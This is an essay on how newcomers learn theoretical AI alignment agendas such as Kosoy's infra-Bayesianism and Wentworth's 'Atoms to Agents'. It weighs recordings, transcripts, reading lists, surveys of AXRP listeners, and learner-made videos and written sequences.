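Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* consists almost entirely of textbooks and papers, on subjects that include functional analysis, game theory and bandits. She marks podcasts as a "bonus" and calls her 2024 video lectures complementary, so someone who followed her advice would spend far more time reading than watching. She used to send the list privately to people who wanted to study her agenda on their own, and she published it because the requests kept increasing, although she hadn't read every book on it from cover to cover.

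She says she uses the list with her MATS scholars, but we can't tell from this whether they ever get to the podcasts.

Filan and Appel are also modest about what listening can do. In a comment below Appel and Kosoy's introduction, Filan hoped that his interview with Kosoy would provide context for the posts, not replace them. Another commenter, evidently Appel, recommends exercises rather than the old posts, because working through problems gives people better feedback and helps them remember more. The commenter concedes that the exercises provide little motivation, but the interview provides plenty, so the two should go well together.

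Kosoy also uses recordings to recruit mentees. In the announcement of her 2025 course, *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, she suggests that viewers who feel ready for research apply to work with her in the PIBBSS fellowship. The February 2025 and January 2026 calls for mentorship applicants link to her reading list.

### A watch party

In 2021, LessWrong users could join a Sunday watch party on Zoom for Filan's interview with Kosoy. The plan was to spend 30 minutes listening to the interview or reading the transcript, then 90 minutes discussing it. People who only wanted the discussion could arrive half an hour late. LessWrong estimates that the transcript takes 36 minutes to read, so many people who came for the whole event probably didn't finish it. The organisers seem to have wanted the interview mainly to start a conversation.

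A discussion makes people explain what they have just heard, but a group of beginners can also agree on a mistake, and the watch party's organisers didn't say in their announcement that Kosoy would be there. Appel offered readers of the 2020 posts something better, a group reading on a Discord server where the authors could answer questions. The watch party is at best anecdotal evidence, because we know only what the organisers planned, not how many people came or what they learned.

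### Downloads and plays

The Long-Term Future Fund's figure of 200 to 400 downloads per AXRP episode dates from early March 2021. On the podcast app Castbox, Filan's *AXRP* page showed 82 subscribers and 1,733 plays when the podcast had 60 episodes, or about 29 plays per episode. Most listeners presumably use other apps or YouTube, and some people only read the transcripts. On AXRP's *Supporting the podcast* page, Filan says the audience is small enough for one person's feedback to be informative. These figures don't cover individual episodes, so we can't tell how many people heard the episodes with Kosoy, Garrabrant or Wentworth.

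Even a view count for one video would be hard to interpret. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch (2025) estimated how much time people spend watching AI safety videos on YouTube, assuming that an average view covers a third of the video. One creator replied that the figure for his most popular podcasts was 12%. At that rate, an average view of one of Wentworth's videos, which are each about an hour long, would last about seven minutes.

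Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. These anecdotes suggest that video can change someone's career, but Miles makes explainers for a general audience, which are very different from a six-hour whiteboard session.

### What listeners say about AXRP

At the start of the AXRP episode with Kosoy, Filan asked listeners to complete a survey, and AXRP (2023) announced another about their careers. Neither set of results seems to be public.

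Filan published the results of a 2022 survey that asked people to rate 24 resources on AI alignment on scales from 0 to 4, counting only those they had used for more than half an hour. Ninety-nine people gave ratings. Other people promoted the survey because respondents who knew Filan was running it might have rated his podcast too generously.

| Question about AXRP | People paid to do technical alignment research | People trying to enter the field |
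|---|---|---|
| How useful was it to you? | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| How likely are you to recommend it to a newcomer? | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| How likely are you to recommend it to a professional? | 3.3 | Not reported |

Professionals were likely to recommend AXRP to each other (a score of 3 means a probability of 60–80%), but only about as likely as not to recommend it to a newcomer (a score of 2 means 40–60%). Filan found this a bit disappointing, because he had hoped to help people explore research they hadn't read much about. But the newcomers who had listened found AXRP almost as useful as the professionals did, and the difference is within the margin of error.

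Only about 23 people rated AXRP. We can estimate this because Filan reported both each resource's average rating and that average multiplied by the number of people who had used it. About 14 of the 23 were trying to enter the field and about 8 were professionals.

The survey also allows a rough comparison between recordings and meeting researchers in person. About 35 people rated conversations with alignment researchers at conferences, giving them an average usefulness rating of 3.1, compared with 2.6 for AXRP. Talks by researchers averaged 2.5 at most, although more than half of respondents had used them. Collins's laser builders also depended on people they could question. However, someone who talks to researchers at a conference may already know enough to ask good questions, which would make the conversation more useful to them than to a beginner.

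All these ratings are self-reports, and they cover the whole podcast, which is mostly about other kinds of alignment research. Respondents rated usefulness rather than saying what they had learned. Filan later decided he preferred to ask people directly whether they had learned something from a resource.

There is a little evidence about individuals. In a review on Rephonic, a podcast directory, someone new to machine learning says they listen to AXRP to see what the research field looks like. An interview could serve this modest purpose well even if the listener can't follow the mathematics.

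The evidence about Kosoy's episode is anecdotal. In Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues (2023), *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, Oliver Habryka explains a $100,000 grant to Kosoy. He writes that he hadn't found anyone who could explain her work to him in a relatively straightforward way. He had heard that the AXRP interview was a better place to start than earlier material, but he doesn't say who told him or whether the interview helped him. In the same report, Bergal says she didn't look closely at the survey data when recommending a grant for 12 more AXRP episodes, because she was already inclined to fund them.

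### Learners who made their own videos

In 2022 Jack Parker and a collaborator spent about 400 joint hours learning infra-Bayesianism, which is about five full-time weeks each if they split the work evenly. Appel mentored them during a summer research fellowship. They learned mainly by working through Appel's exercises together and turning them into a more polished problem set. They then spent another 320 hours writing, filming and editing explanatory videos.

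They thought the original posts were accessible only to people with graduate-level mathematics, and that even those readers would benefit from a gentle overview first. They chose video because few people were using it to teach alignment, and because it let them relate to their audience more personally. Parker often stops in the middle of a LessWrong post to find a video of the author speaking and get a better sense of who the author is. This use has little to do with tacit knowledge, and a study that tested only what viewers had learned could easily miss it.

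The first four videos cover background that some viewers can skip. Later ones explain where infra-Bayesianism fits in Kosoy's agenda and describe Pre-DCA, a proposed method for aligning an AI. Kosoy was changing the method so quickly that the makers expected parts of that video to be out of date by the time people watched it. Kosoy checked parts five to eight for accuracy.

Someone who wanted to try the problem set asked whether the videos would spoil it. The makers said no, because the videos are much less technical. They recommended watching the videos first, since otherwise the exercises could feel like abstract mathematics with no connection to alignment. People who didn't want to watch a long series could read a short explanation at the end of the problem set.

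This advice is plausible, but the makers had learned mostly from exercises and were describing what they wished they'd had. They didn't report whether viewers did better on the problems. One commenter expected the series to become the standard introduction and was surprised it had so few upvotes. Appel and Kosoy now send beginners to Gelb's written sequence instead.

### Gelb's written sequence

People kept trying to explain infra-Bayesianism after Kosoy's March 2021 interview. Forum users wrote a "distillation" in 2022 and a "very non-technical explanation" in 2023. LessWrong also lists a March 2022 job offer for someone to help communicate the theory, and a year later somebody offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. The interview may have helped people get started, but they still wanted a better text.

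Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published during 2025, has five parts.

1. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains the motivation, especially nonrealizability.
2. The next part reviews ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret, traps and what it means for an agent to be able to learn.
3. Gelb then replaces single probability distributions with convex sets of them, and redefines regret and learnability to match.
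4. She applies this to decision processes in which an action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state. An agent can lump detailed states together and still have a guarantee about the original problem.
5. The last part introduces more general objects than sets of distributions and uses them for Newcomb's problem and its relatives. One version includes noise, as in the solution Kosoy explained to Filan.

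Appel and Kosoy argued in their first post that plain sets of distributions weren't enough, but Gelb gives readers two parts to get used to plain sets before she goes beyond them. Her order is close to that of Kosoy's 2024 lectures. She may have followed the lectures, or the subject may be easier to teach in that order.

Text is also easier to correct. A reader of the second part noticed that the probabilities in one definition didn't add up to 1 and suggested a fix. An author can correct a formula in a post in a minute, but would have to edit or re-record a lecture to fix one on a whiteboard.

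### Repairs to Wentworth's videos

Wentworth put no effort into editing "Atoms to Agents" and invited viewers to clean up the videos and repost them. One viewer raised the volume and reduced the noise, and Wentworth linked to that version instead. Another added subtitles and cut out the silences. The whiteboard was sometimes hard to see, so Wentworth posted photographs of it in a comment. Someone else offered to buy him a microphone, and he bought one himself.

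We can infer from these repairs that a few people cared enough about the material to improve it for others. One viewer's comment is better evidence that somebody learned from it. The viewer asked why people can so often break problems into smaller ones, and listed six ways of doing so, including one based on Wentworth's example of a maze. They suggested that most of these methods work because the world has locality and symmetry. Wentworth introduces those two properties in the first video and doesn't discuss factoring problems until the last two, so the viewer had connected ideas from opposite ends of the series. They said that one method, restating a problem in another form, still felt like a mystery.

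### A retelling from memory

Wentworth also encouraged people to make their own versions of "Atoms to Agents". In November 2025 a blogger published one, *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*. The blogger credits the ideas to Wentworth, but wrote the post without consulting notes or videos and without showing it to him. The post begins with a warning that it might be very wrong or incomplete.

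The blogger doesn't say whether they learned the material from the videos, from Wentworth's posts or from hearing him explain it in person. Differences between the blog post and the videos could therefore come from bad memory, another source or deliberate changes, which makes the post less useful as a test of what people remember from the videos.

The blogger keeps Wentworth's question of how parts that aren't agents can combine into something with goals, and the idea that selection shapes those parts, but drops most of the physics and biology, including locality, chaos, membranes and the genome. The blogger replaces these with a scheme of three categories, which are tools (a hammer), simple agents with one fixed goal (a thermostat) and complex agents with several goals (a cat). The blogger presents this scheme as part of the "Atoms to Agents frame", but it isn't in Wentworth's outline of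 the lectures.

The blogger then asks how a complex agent trades off its goals, and finds the available answers unsatisfactory. The implicit prices in Wentworth's outline are the beginning of an answer. The retelling doesn't mention them, so someone who read only the blog could think Wentworth doesn't address the question.

The post also contains ideas that may be worthwhile. The blogger asks whether a river that keeps breaking through levees is an agent or part of the environment, and suggests borrowing a model of organisations from cybernetics. The blogger labels only the cybernetics idea as new, so readers can't tell whether the rest came from Wentworth, and the post is a poor guide to his intuitions.

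### Searching a recording

Missing files are a worse problem than poor sound, which viewers can sometimes repair. A reader of another alignment sequence wanted to watch the accompanying lectures but found that the link to the YouTube channel no longer worked. The author supplied a new one only because the reader asked.

Many people also want to search or skim a recording. When Ozzie Gooen published a filmed conversation about AI risk, he asked how important the transcript was. One reader replied that it was much easier to skim than a video, and another said they wouldn't have watched the video without one. These are self-reports about a different subject, but someone looking for Kosoy's explanation of the Nirvana trick has the same need. Gooen's recording took an hour and a half, and the transcript cost $140 and took about five hours of his team's time, which is a lot of work for a researcher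 who films lectures as a favour.

Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, provides an edited transcript along with short highlight clips for beginners.

### Asking a language model

A newcomer can now give a transcript to a language model and ask it to find a passage, explain a term or write a quiz. Many people probably do this, but nobody seems to have published an account of doing it with these recordings.

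The closest evidence is about how AI changes a transcript. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for AI safety software, shares an AI-made transcript of a conversation with Habryka. He warns that the AI made notable edits for readability and sometimes distorted what the speaker meant, and he tells readers to listen to the audio if they care about exact wording.

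Such editing could remove the most interesting parts of an interview with a theorist. For example, it might keep Garrabrant's remark about myopic AI but cut his correction of it. AXRP's transcripts have the opposite fault of preserving slips, such as Kosoy's "non-realizable strategies". A language model might spot that slip or convincingly explain the wrong word.

A model can also answer follow-up questions, which a recording can't. This should help a newcomer with convex sets or Newcomb's problem, where they can check the answer. But Garrabrant doesn't explain in the transcripts why he prefers partitions to coordinates, so a model that has only the transcripts would have to guess his reasons, and a newcomer would find it hard to tell a good guess from his real view.

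### From recordings to original work

There is no clear case of someone going from recordings alone to original research on these agendas. The people whose histories are easiest to trace also had contact with the theorists or their collaborators. Appel mentored Parker. Gelb contributed to Parker's videos in 2022, three years before she published her own sequence. One of Kosoy's MATS scholars wrote the haggling post.

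Marcus Ogren edited Kosoy's 2024 lectures, so he must know them unusually well. In April 2025 he published original work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, but Kosoy says the lectures don't cover that topic, and he is also married to her.

The recordings may still have been important despite this pattern. People thank their mentors more often than they thank a podcast, and someone who got interested through a video and then joined MATS would appear in the record as a mentored student. The viewer who wrote about factoring problems may have had no contact with Wentworth beyond the comments, but that viewer's comment, though promising, was far from a research result.

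Kosoy herself started without a mentor. She told Petillo that she came across some papers on mathematical models of general AI by chance, read LessWrong and began posting her own ideas there. Invitations to workshops followed, then funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She already had a mathematics degree and long experience designing algorithms, and she learned from texts, not videos. Her later collaborators found her because she had published her ideas.
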